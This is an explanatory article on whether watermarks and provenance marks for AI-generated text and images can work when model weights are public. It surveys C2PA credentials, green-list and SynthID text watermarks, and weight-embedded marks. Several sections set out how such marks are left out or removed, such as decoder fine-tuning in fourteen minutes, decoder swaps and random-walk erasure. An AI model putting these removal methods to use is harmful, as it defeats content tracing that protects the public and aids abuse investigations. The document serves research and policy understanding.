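# Can watermarking and provenance tracing work when model weights are open?

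## How is AI output marked, and which marks can a user of open weights leave out?

Developers of generative AI mark the text, images, audio and video their models produce so that people can later tell where the content came from. Some marks are visible labels, but most of the technical work goes into marks that people do not notice and software can read. These are either signed records stored in the file or watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content itself that a matching detector can find. People want these marks to catch cheats and networks of propaganda bots, and to keep synthetic text out of the data that trains the next model. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark output in machine-readable form, and several large companies have started marking text because of it.

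A generative model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets by training. Some companies keep that file on their own servers and sell access to it. Their users send a request and get back a finished picture or paragraph, mark included. Other companies publish the file. A model has open weights when anyone can download those numbers, run the model on their own machine and change it. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are well-known language models of this kind, and Stable Diffusion is a well-known image generator. (Many researchers call these models "open-source", although the training data often stays private.)

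A model's weights need a program to load them, feed in the prompt and turn the result into words or pixels. A developer can therefore put a mark in the weights, in the program that runs them, or in the metadata of the finished file. When the model runs on a company's server, the company controls all three. Once the weights are public, whoever downloads the model controls the program and the file, and only a mark inside the weights comes with the download.

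### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. A credential records where a file came from, how it was created or edited, and who signed the record, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The signer uses a private key to sign the record together with a digest of the file, and anyone can check the signature against the signer's public certificate. The check fails if somebody later edits the record or the file. The record can be very short. On files from Claude, Anthropic's model, it notes Claude's involvement and includes nothing about the user, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

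Credentials are easy to lose. OpenAI says they can be lost through stripping, uploads and downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots. Most of this involves no bad intent. A screenshot, for example, is a new file, so it doesn't include the old file's metadata.

A person who runs an image generator at home may have no credential to remove, because attaching one is up to the program that runs the model, and the program's author may not have included that feature. A developer cannot release its private signing key with public weights, since anyone who downloaded it could then sign anything in the developer's name. A local program could sign with its own certificate if its author obtained one, but nothing in the weights requires it to.

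A missing credential therefore proves nothing about a file's origin, because too many kinds of file lack one. OpenAI's public checking tool draws no conclusion when it finds no signal. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* gives reasons why even a file from the company's own products might have no signal: it may predate the scheme, come from an unsupported product or export path, or have lost its metadata. Pictures that people make with local models can also lack credentials, as do photographs from cameras that don't sign their files.

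Defenders of credentials reasonably reply that genuine files can be marked instead. A camera can sign a photograph when it is taken, and a newsroom can sign what it publishes. Readers can then look for proof that a file is genuine rather than proof that it is fake. This works whatever users of open models do, because a forger without the newsroom's key cannot produce its signature. Anthropic mentions that camera manufacturers already use C2PA. IPTC, the news industry's metadata standards body, reads the EU's code of practice on marking AI content as encouraging publishers to include fuller information about their material in C2PA records.

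Signing can establish provenance only for files whose makers signed them and whose signatures are still intact. It doesn't help with a bystander's phone video that has passed through three messaging apps. A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera that signs its photos can also photograph an AI-generated image on a screen.

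### The script that came with Stable Diffusion

A watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot, so in May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to its images alongside the metadata. OpenAI can do this because every image passes through its own systems. Users can run Stable Diffusion on their own computers, so its images don't have to pass through the developer's systems.

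When Stable Diffusion's developers released its weights in August 2022, they also published a sample script for generating pictures from text prompts. After the model produced a picture, the script used an off-the-shelf library to hide a short, fixed string of characters in it through changes too faint to see. The stated purpose was to help viewers identify the images as machine-generated. The watermarking didn't involve the weights, which produced the same picture whether or not the script then marked it.

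People could get unmarked images without attacking the watermark. The original script was a bare demonstration that ran from a command line, and people wanted a graphical interface, lower memory use, and tools for retouching part of an image. So hobbyists and companies wrote their own programs around the same weights. If a program's author left out the watermarking step, its images were unmarked, and many of its users probably never knew that the original script added a watermark. That script was also public, and anyone could edit it.

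Watermark researchers usually test robustness, meaning how well a mark survives changes to the output such as cropping or compression. Robustness doesn't help when a user leaves out the Stable Diffusion watermark, because the picture never receives the mark. Stable Signature, a later method, was meant to prevent this by training the mark into the image generator itself.

### Hiding a signal in word choice

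Text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to live in the choice of words. The scheme that most later work builds on or argues with comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it produces a score for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and the program that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The watermark goes in between:

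1. The program takes the token just written and computes a hash of it, a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same token.
2. It uses that number to seed a random number generator, which splits the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is γ (a quarter, say).
3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws the next token, and starts again with a fresh split.

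The bonus matters only where the model has several plausible next tokens. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so much more likely than any other that the model picks it whether it is green or red. Where twenty continuations would do equally well, the bonus makes the model favor the green ones. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4, so if every token were equally likely, a green share of 25% in the vocabulary would become about 71% in the text. The green share in real prose falls between those two figures.

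The detector does not need the model. Anyone who knows the hashing rule can rebuild each split, count the green tokens and ask how surprising the count is. For a text of T tokens with G green ones, Kirchenbauer and colleagues use

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. A writer who doesn't know which tokens are green will use about 50 of them by chance. If the passage has 80, then z = (80 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 30 / 6.12, or about 4.9. If scores follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce one that high about once in two million passages. A detector with its threshold at z = 4 would flag this passage, along with any other 200-token passage that has 75 or more green tokens.

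The bell curve understates the chance of a false alarm. For the same example, the exact binomial calculation gives about one chance in 450,000, which is still tiny but more than four times the bell-curve estimate. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that z-scores are imprecise and let through more false alarms than the theory predicts. Repetition can inflate the score further. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair once.

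A detector is judged by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of marked items it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of unmarked items it wrongly flags. Raising the detection threshold lowers both rates, so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small language model, on news-style prompts, with half the vocabulary green and the threshold at z = 4. The TPR was 98.4%, at a theoretical FPR of 3 in 100,000. In most of the passages the detector missed, the model had few plausible next words to choose from, often because it was reproducing memorised text. When the researchers excluded the quarter of passages where the choice was narrowest, the detector flagged all the rest.

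The signal also survives a fair amount of editing. For a stricter version of the scheme, which bans red tokens outright and makes half the vocabulary green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text in which an adversary who knows the lists changes 200 tokens. Each change can turn two positions red, because a token also determines which tokens are green at the next position. Even if every change does this, 600 green tokens remain, compared with the 500 expected by chance, and z is still about 6.3. They estimate that removing the mark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of it or more.

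This arithmetic applies to a person who has the text and wants to remove the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed their scheme for proprietary models, and a person who has the weights can avoid the mark much more easily. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. The weights give a probability distribution, p, over the next token. A generation-time watermark is a function f, applied by the software running the model, that turns p into a slightly different distribution, f(p). The software then draws the token from f(p), but someone with open weights can draw from p instead.

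If a user leaves out the watermarking code, no scores change and no surplus of green tokens builds up. The detector then flags the text only at the false positive rate, as it would human writing, which is 3 times in 100,000 at the setting above. OPT-1.3B is itself an open-weight model, and the 98.4% detection rate depended on the sampling code that the experimenters chose to run with it.

### Google DeepMind published its code, and OpenAI waited

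*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark for its Gemini chatbot. Like the green-list watermark, it changes only sampling, the step where the program draws a token, and not training. The green list makes some tokens more likely, while SynthID-Text keeps the odds much as they were and uses a secret key and the last few words, instead of a random number, to choose the token.

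Anthropic, whose Claude watermark is a version of SynthID-Text with its own key, compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi. Nobody at the table would notice, but someone who knew the moves came from pi could check the record afterwards. Watermarking doesn't seem to reduce quality. Anthropic reports that when Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to part of Gemini's traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those for unwatermarked answers.

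Google DeepMind also released the method's code for free on GitHub, in Google's toolkit for responsible AI development and on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* reported. A developer of open models can use this tested method with its own key, train its own detector, and mark everything that its own website or paid service produces. A hosting company that runs somebody else's open model can do the same.

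Copying a model's weights to another machine does not copy or turn on the watermarking code. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common way to run open language models, the watermark is an optional setting that the user supplies when generating text. Without that setting, the model produces text without a watermark. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* says that the tool "is not built to directly stop motivated adversaries", and that the signal is weaker on factual answers and much weaker after thorough rewriting or translation.

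Even on a company's own servers, the watermark depends on how the model runs. Anthropic cautions on a help page that text from Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k, the settings that control how freely the model chooses among likely words. A company can restrict those settings, but someone running open weights controls all of them and the code behind them.

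Even if many developers chose to watermark their output, each could build a detector only for its own watermark, as Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints*. Someone checking a paragraph of unknown origin would have to try one detector after another, and if none found a watermark, the paragraph could still have come from a model that doesn't add one.

OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2024 but did not release it. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company said it had put audio and visual marking first because people widely consider those media riskier. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been created by AI* quotes OpenAI describing the text watermark as highly accurate and effective against local changes such as paraphrasing, but less robust when somebody translated the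 whole text or had another model reword it. OpenAI said this made the watermark "trivial to circumvention by bad actors".

OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to watermark its text. The software developer Willison (2024) quoted a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's internal surveys from April 2023. People worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT's own users, 69% expected false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. Willison concluded that a vendor who watermarks alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage for little benefit, because a determined cheat will use another vendor.

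That argument is somewhat weaker now that the EU requires every provider serving its market to mark AI output. The requirement addresses the problem of rival vendors that don't mark their output, but it does much less about models that people have already downloaded.

On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would watermark text after all, citing EU law. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, will get the watermark in the EU in the weeks after the announcement. Business customers using OpenAI's API can turn it on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations may use the detector, because OpenAI worries about missed watermarks and false alarms. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still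 calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

In OpenAI's tests of its textGrain method, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI said the rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where often only one next symbol is correct. Changing 25% of the words reduced detection to 17%.

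Those numbers are much worse than the 98.4% of 2023, even with a much higher FPR. On 10,000 essays that students wrote without a chatbot, a detector with a 1% FPR would flag about 100; at 3 in 100,000 it would probably flag none. The two tests used different models, texts and methods, so the gap doesn't show which scheme is better. Part of the explanation may be that δ = 2 biases word choice more than a company would accept in a product where customers notice the prose. Newer chat models also tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words than OPT-1.3B did, which leaves less room for a watermark.

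Whether these marks are worth adding depends on whose output one wants to identify. Srinivasan aims only to make evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content stays identifiable. A generation-time watermark can do that when people paste text from a company's app, at least for longer passages that nobody rewrites. For people who run open weights, the watermark is a setting in their own software, and it is often off by default. OpenAI plans to publish textGrain's code, as Google DeepMind did with SynthID-Text. Publishing it will help developers mark the output of their own services, but not text that other people generate with a downloaded model. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that to mark that text, the developer has to build the watermark into the weights before releasing them.

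## Can a watermark built into an open image generator survive?

Stable Diffusion's watermark was easy to lose because it was added in a separate step that other programs could leave out. Researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria removed that step by altering an image generator's weights so that every picture it produces contains a fixed 48-bit message (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023, *The Stable Signature*). Earlier researchers had built marks into an older family of image generators, but they had to do it during the original training, which for Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000. Stable Signature takes one minute on one graphics processor (GPU), once the developer has a network that can read the message.

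Stable Diffusion and similar models start with a latent, a compressed grid of numbers filled with random noise. They remove the noise step by step, guided by the prompt, and then a smaller network called a decoder turns the latent into pixels. Every picture goes through the decoder, so Fernandez and colleagues put the watermark there.

The researchers first trained two networks together: one hid random 48-bit messages in photographs, and the other, the extractor, read them back after cropping, resizing and JPEG compression. They then discarded the network that hid the messages and adjusted the extractor so that each bit it reads from an unmarked picture is like a fair coin flip.

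Next they chose one message and fine-tuned the decoder to minimise a loss with two parts:

L = L_message + λ · L_image

The message loss grows as the bits the extractor reads from a picture differ more from the chosen 48. The image loss grows as the picture differs more visibly from the one the original decoder makes from the same latent. The weight λ balances the two losses, and raising it makes the pictures more faithful but weakens the mark. The decoder learned to put the signal in textured areas, where people don't notice it, and to keep it out of plain backgrounds.

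To test a picture, the developer runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 bits match. An unmarked picture matches 24 on average. The chance that it matches at least 41 is

P = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 87.8 million / 281 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 3 in 10 million. (C(48,41) is the number of ways to choose which 41 bits match.) With a threshold of 40 bits the chance would be about 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms below one in a million. A platform that received a billion unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 310 of them. The best detector that Fernandez and colleagues knew of for unmarked AI images would wrongly flag 10 million, and it would still miss half of the generated ones.

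At an even stricter setting, with one false alarm in a billion, the test caught 99% of unedited pictures. That fell to 84% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and to 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and JPEG compression. The researchers calculated the false alarm rate from the coin-flip assumption because a sample of 1,000 pictures is too small to measure it.

They also gave each copy of the model a different message, so they could trace a picture to the user who made it. Among 100,000 users, they identified the right one for 98% of unedited pictures and 40% of pictures with the combined edits. This works for a company that gives each customer a separate copy, but a public download gives everyone the same file, so the message identifies only the model.

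### Fourteen minutes on one GPU

Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove their own watermark. Passing a watermarked picture through the original, unmarked encoder and decoder erased the message with little visible damage. They considered it a strong assumption that an attacker would have the originals, because a developer need not release them, but Stable Diffusion's developers already had. They also fine-tuned the watermarked decoder on clean pictures. This result looked good for the watermark, because the pictures developed visible flaws before much of the message was lost.

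Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, repeated the second experiment with a training objective that better preserved detail, and removed the mark. The group, at Duke University, took a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a Stable Signature mark and fine-tuned only its decoder, which is about a tenth the size of the network that removes the noise. In each of three tests, they used 4,000 ordinary images from a different public collection. Fine-tuning took 14 minutes on one GPU when they had the model's encoder, the network that turns pictures into latents, and about six days when they didn't. Stable Diffusion's developers published the encoder.

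Afterwards the detector missed more than 94% of the test pictures, even though it needed only 37 matching bits. The detector in the Meta tests had caught 99% of unedited pictures at a much stricter threshold, though with a different generator. Bit accuracy, the share of bits that the extractor reads correctly, fell below 66%, compared with 99% in the Meta tests. Random guessing would get 50% right, so traces of the message may remain. An investigator with hundreds of pictures from one source could perhaps pool them, but too little remains to identify a single picture.

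The pictures stayed good by the measure Hu and colleagues used, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is zero when they match. Compared with the marked model's own output, the 14-minute version scored 18 and the six-day version 26. JPEG compression heavy enough to hide the mark about as well scored 61. A hundred test pictures is a small sample for this measure, but Hu and colleagues also say the results look almost the same.

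The effort needed to remove a watermark matters more than the exact score. Someone who cleans marked pictures one at a time has to repeat the work for each one, but someone who alters the decoder gets unmarked pictures from then on and can post the altered decoder for others to use.

A user may not even need 14 minutes. If an unmarked decoder for the same model is already public, they can swap it in for the marked one. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues at Meta, 2026) lists decoder replacement as a weakness of marking the decoder, including in the paper's own new method.

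### Moving the mark deeper

That method, DistSeal, can instead put the mark in the network that produces the latent. Rebuffi and colleagues first trained a network to hide 64 bits in latents. Then they continued the generator's ordinary training on marked latents, so it learned to produce them itself. The extractor read 99.5% of the bits correctly from their diffusion model's unedited pictures, and 94.8% on average after a range of edits. Swapping in a clean decoder does little to remove the mark, because the latent already contains it.

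Fine-tuning the generator weakens the mark. The researchers used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains only a small set of added weights, on 50 unmarked pictures of a single subject. Bit accuracy was 82% after 2,500 steps of gentle training and 70% after more aggressive training. For a second kind of generator, the figures were 76% and 65%.

Whether a detector would still work depends on the threshold. If the bits read from unmarked pictures again behave like coin flips, a 64-bit detector needs 51 matches to keep false alarms below one in a million. An average picture would just pass at 82% accuracy, with about 52 matches, but fail at 70%, with about 45. Rebuffi and colleagues were imitating a user who adapts the model to their own subject, not an attacker, and this kind of adaptation is one of the main reasons people want open image models.

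That kind of fine-tuning doesn't change the decoder, so a mark in the decoder is unaffected. The developer therefore has to choose between a mark that fades when people customise the generator and one that disappears when they swap the decoder. Marking both parts would help against people who change only one. Rebuffi and colleagues say that removal remains possible.

Kung, Waseda and colleagues (*AngelFingerprint*, 2026) try to make the mark hard to find. They built it into a version of Stable Diffusion 3 set up for editing photographs, changing only the values of the weights. The code and the structure of the network stay the same, so a user who inspects them finds no watermarking part to delete. The mark also carries more information than a model's name, because it encodes the user's editing instruction as a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. Given 200 candidate instructions,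 the extractor picked the right one 86% of the time, while programs that guessed from the picture alone were right around 20% of the time.

This could show that somebody asked a model to add a weapon to a news photograph. Whoever holds the extractor can also learn something about what users typed, which many users would object to. Hiding the watermark protects it from people who look for a component to remove, but a user who fine-tunes the model for some other purpose may damage it without knowing it was there. People can also avoid the watermark by using the original Stable Diffusion 3 weights, which are public and don't contain it.

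Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Semantic Prompts* that their watermark survived the model changes they tested. But they designed it for a company that runs its own model and alters it to save computing power or add features, such as new picture styles. The company's server adds special words to each prompt, and those words determine the watermark's message. Someone running the weights at home would control those words and could therefore change the message.

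Watermarks tied to particular image models have done poorly in independent tests. For example, *When There Is No Decoder* (2025), whose experiments assume no access to the extractor, reports that blurring and fine-tuning reduced bit accuracy to as little as 47.92%, which is no better than guessing.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can erase any watermark, however it is designed, without making the output noticeably worse.

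1. The attacker can judge quality. Given a prompt and two pictures, they can tell whether the second answers the prompt at least as well as the first.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have some reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The proof imagines an attacker who starts from a marked picture, makes random changes, and keeps only those that do no harm. After enough steps the picture is close to a random draw from all the good answers to the prompt. The attacker never knew the secret key, so the place where this walk ends does not depend on it. But a usable detector must rarely flag pictures that somebody made without the key. If its false positive rate is ε, it flags the final picture with a probability of only about ε, and the attacker succeeds with a probability close to 1 − ε. (The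 simplest version of the theorem guarantees half of that, because it makes the second assumption only for pictures of at least middling quality.)

The attacker needs one marked picture, a way to judge quality and a weaker model to make the changes, but does not need the generator's weights or to know which watermarking scheme the developer chose. The theorem therefore applies equally to a picture from a closed service.

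The assumptions are open to question. The walk cannot work when a prompt has only one good answer, but, as with text, such a prompt leaves no room for a watermark either. Judging pictures automatically was harder than judging text in 2023. Zhang and colleagues expected it to get easier as models improved, which would favour the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on Stable Signature, using an older Stable Diffusion model to repaint small patches until each picture had 100 accepted changes. Before the attack, an unmarked picture had about a 6 in a million chance of matching the message as well as the average marked picture did. After the attack, the chance was about 6 in 100, which makes a match too weak as evidence to accuse anyone. GPT-4 rated the originals slightly better, by 0.09 on a scale where 1 would mean a strong preference every time. Zhang and colleagues call these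 image results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the one they attacked.

The theorem doesn't establish how many attempts the attack needs, because that number grows with the length of the walk, and nobody knows how long the walk is for real pictures in general. Zhang and colleagues say their attack is not very efficient. It also ends with a different picture that fits the same prompt, so it is less useful to someone who wants to keep the original picture than to someone who would accept any tropical beach.

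They also accept that weaker marks are useful against people who make little effort, and for keeping AI output out of training data. Such marks are very useful on a closed service, since most people who save a picture from an app do nothing further to it. With open weights, a casual user gets whatever mark is in the version they download. If the popular version has a clean decoder, they make unmarked pictures without any effort. In this respect, the 14-minute result is a bigger problem for open models than the theorem.

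### Sexual abuse imagery

Offenders have fine-tuned open image models to make child sexual abuse imagery, including of real children whose photographs they had. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed, has documented this since 2023. Offenders can run the models on their own computers, where no company sees the prompts or the pictures.

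Investigators could infer from a surviving mark that a picture probably came from a particular model. This would help police who are trying to identify children in need of rescue, because searching for children who don't exist leaves less time to find real ones. The mark would not show that no child was harmed, since the offender may have altered a photograph of a real victim or trained the model on such photographs. An unmarked picture could still be synthetic.

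A forged watermark would be worse than a missing one. Fernandez and colleagues warn that someone who obtains the extractor can add a watermark to an ordinary picture. An offender could use this to make a photograph of real abuse look generated, and police who trusted the watermark might stop looking for the child. Keeping the extractor private reduces that danger, but then fewer platforms and police forces can check pictures themselves.

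Platforms would gain less from the watermark than investigators would. Their rules generally forbid this material whether it is photographed or generated, so they can remove it without determining its origin. They could use the watermark to select new uploads for closer review, but nearly all the images flagged would be innocent.

The watermark becomes useful only after someone has made a harmful picture and someone else has found it, so it would not stop the model from producing the picture. Offenders who fine-tune a generator on a small set of pictures also make the kind of change that weakened DistSeal's mark, even if they don't mean to remove it.

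Child-protection bodies rely mainly on hash matching. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation or its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, confirm that a picture is illegal and compute its hash, a short code that stays the same or nearly the same when someone resizes the file. Companies compare uploads against a shared list of these hashes and block matches. This works equally well on photographs and generated pictures, with or without a watermark, but only after someone has found the picture. Generators can produce new pictures faster than analysts can review them, so platforms also use classifiers, which estimate whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse. People then check the pictures the classifiers flag.

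Developers and hosting sites can also act before anyone generates an image. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Developers can remove such images before training, and can keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult pornography, so that a model is less able to combine the two. Hosting sites can take down models fine-tuned for abuse, although copies offenders have already downloaded will keep working.

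## Can text from an open language model, or the model itself, be traced after changes?

To watermark text from an open language model, the developer has to change the weights that set the odds of each next word. The watermark must also be durable, meaning it survives later changes to those weights. Gloaguen and colleagues consider durability essential because people download open models largely to adapt them and share the results.

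### Three ways to put a watermark in the weights

The most common method is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The developer starts with two copies of the same model and runs the teacher with a generation-time watermark, such as the green-list scheme. Training then adjusts the student's weights, θ, to minimise

L(θ) = E_x Σ_t KL( f(p₀(· | x_<t)) ‖ p_θ(· | x_<t) ).

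Here x is a training text and x_<t is the part before position t. The original model assigns probabilities p₀ to the possible next tokens, f adds the watermark to them, and p_θ is the student's probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move further apart. After training, the student produces green tokens more often without any extra software, and the existing detector works on its text. In a simpler variant, the student trains on passages the teacher generated.

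GaussMark, which Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari introduced in 2025, needs no training. The developer picks some of the model's weights, draws a small random number from a bell curve for each one, and adds it. The list of random numbers, ξ, is the secret key. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, give the test for a text y as

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖), where g = ∇ log p_ref(y).

The gradient g, computed from the original model, shows how much a slight increase in each chosen weight would raise or lower the probability of the text. The detector multiplies each of these numbers by the matching number in the key and adds up the products. It divides the sum by both the noise size, σ, and the length of the gradient to get the score, ψ. The marked model tends to write texts that the noise made more likely, so its texts tend to score above zero. For any text unrelated to the key, ψ follows the standard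 bell curve, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%.

Stronger noise makes GaussMark easier to detect but worsens the writing. MarkTune therefore starts with weak noise, then trains the model further with reinforcement learning. This training rewards the model for passages with a high ψ and penalizes it for straying from good human text. For 200-token news passages from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, MarkTune raised the true positive rate (TPR) from 71% to 98% at a 1% FPR, with almost no change in the standard automatic measure of fluency.

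Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the final layer. By that point the model has summarised the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and the layer multiplies h by a large table of weights, U, to get a score for every token. OpenStamp replaces U with U + ΔW. The added table combines three steps:

1. It transforms h so that passages with similar meanings end up close together.
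2. It uses the result to choose among 254 green lists. (The choice is soft, so several lists can be partly active.)
3. It raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen lists.

All three steps are multiplications, so the developer can combine them into one table of the same shape as U, and the user gets a final layer that looks normal. A paraphrase has much the same meaning as the original text, so it tends to lead to the same green lists. The detector calculates how much more likely each token is under the marked model than under the original model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. It flagged at least 99% of Llama-2-7B's passages at a 1% false positive rate. Unlike ψ, this score has no fixed distribution for unmarked text, because its typical value depends on who or what wrote the text, so the developer has to set the threshold by experiment.

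OpenStamp works only if the original final layer stays private. Anyone with both the original and marked layers could subtract one from the other to recover ΔW, so Bakshi and colleagues say the method cannot protect models whose original weights are already public. They released marked versions of four popular open models, but these can only be demonstrations because people can still download the originals. Watermarks made by distillation or GaussMark are just as easy to avoid once a clean copy is public.

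### What survives ordinary changes

Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well such watermarks last. They marked Llama-2-7B with GaussMark and with two distilled watermarks, one based on green lists and the other on KTH, which uses a secret random sequence to choose tokens. They also tested Unremovable, which permanently favours some tokens over others. It needs a component that the main open models lack, so a user can find that component and switch it off.

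The researchers then made four kinds of change that are common among users of open models:

- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on a smaller machine.
- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero.
- Merging combines the weights of related models.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data.

After each change, the model wrote 100 passages of 200 tokens each from news prompts. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at a 5% false positive rate for some of the settings tested.

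| Change to the model | Distilled green list | Distilled KTH | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98% | 77% | 99% | 97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 100% | 79% | not tested | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 51% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 23% | 29% |

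Quantization and pruning did little harm, probably because both are meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Merging and fine-tuning did much more. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the best detector caught 29% of the model's passages at a threshold that would flag 5% of human ones. Each test used only 100 passages, so a detection rate near 50% could be off by about ten points, but these drops are far larger. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was durable against all four kinds of change.

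The mathematics row looks better partly because the test passages were news. The watermark was much weaker when the researchers tested the same models on mathematical text. This is bad for tracing, because people who fine-tune a model for a subject will mostly use it for that subject.

Longer distillation makes the watermark somewhat more resistant to fine-tuning. Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the green-list watermark on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the TPR at a 5% FPR was 84%, compared with 73% for the usual distillation. They also trained a model from scratch to imitate the marked teacher, so that it had never learned from unmarked text. Its TPR after fine-tuning on mathematics was 96%, compared with 66%. Doing this for a large model would be expensive, and nobody knows whether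 the gain would carry over.

### Better watermarks, and what their numbers mean

Part of the weakness comes from distillation itself, because a student learns the green-list rule imperfectly while the detector still tests for the original rule. To address this, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, propose a method called OpenMark, which trains a small second network alongside the model. This network selects which tokens to favour and adapts towards patterns that are easy for the model to learn. The developer keeps the network and uses it as the detector.

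They also looked at why fine-tuning erases watermarks, and found that most of the damage comes from tokens in the new text that the watermark disfavours. OpenMark prepares the model for this with a second term in the loss:

L_sim(θ) + β [ L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ′) ].

L_sim is a distillation loss like the one above. L_anti measures how badly the model imitates a teacher with the watermark reversed, and θ′ is the model after one small step towards that reversed teacher. The bracketed term therefore measures how far that step would undo the watermark, and training keeps it small. The constant β sets the weight of this term.

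On Llama-3-8B, OpenMark's true positive rate (TPR) was 92% at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) before any changes. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on mathematics and measured the TPR at a 5% FPR. OpenMark's TPR was 70% after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier method they tested. After an equal merge with the unmarked original model, OpenMark's TPR was 57%, compared with at most 34% for the earlier methods.

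This is progress, but a 37% detection rate is too low for judging single texts. Suppose somebody runs the detector on 1,000 texts by people and 100 by the fine-tuned model. It flags 37 of the model's texts, misses the other 63, and wrongly flags 50 of the human ones. More than half of the flagged texts are then by people, so a school could not fairly accuse a student on this evidence.

The same detector could be useful against a network of bots. Of 100 texts posted by one account, it should flag about 5 if people wrote them all and about 37 if the model did, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But the investigator has to know that the texts share a source, and one person's writing habits may trigger the detector repeatedly.

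OpenStamp did well after lighter fine-tuning. Bakshi and colleagues trained watermarked versions of Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers used to turn raw models into assistants. At a 1% FPR, OpenStamp's detector still flagged every news passage and 70% of answers to instructions, which are most of what an assistant writes. GaussMark managed 30% on those answers and the distilled green list 9%, while Unremovable did about as well as OpenStamp. OpenStamp's rate was only 45% with another model, Mistral-7B. Longer fine-tuning on web text, up to about 60 million tokens, weakened every watermark they tested, although OpenStamp stayed the easiest to detect.

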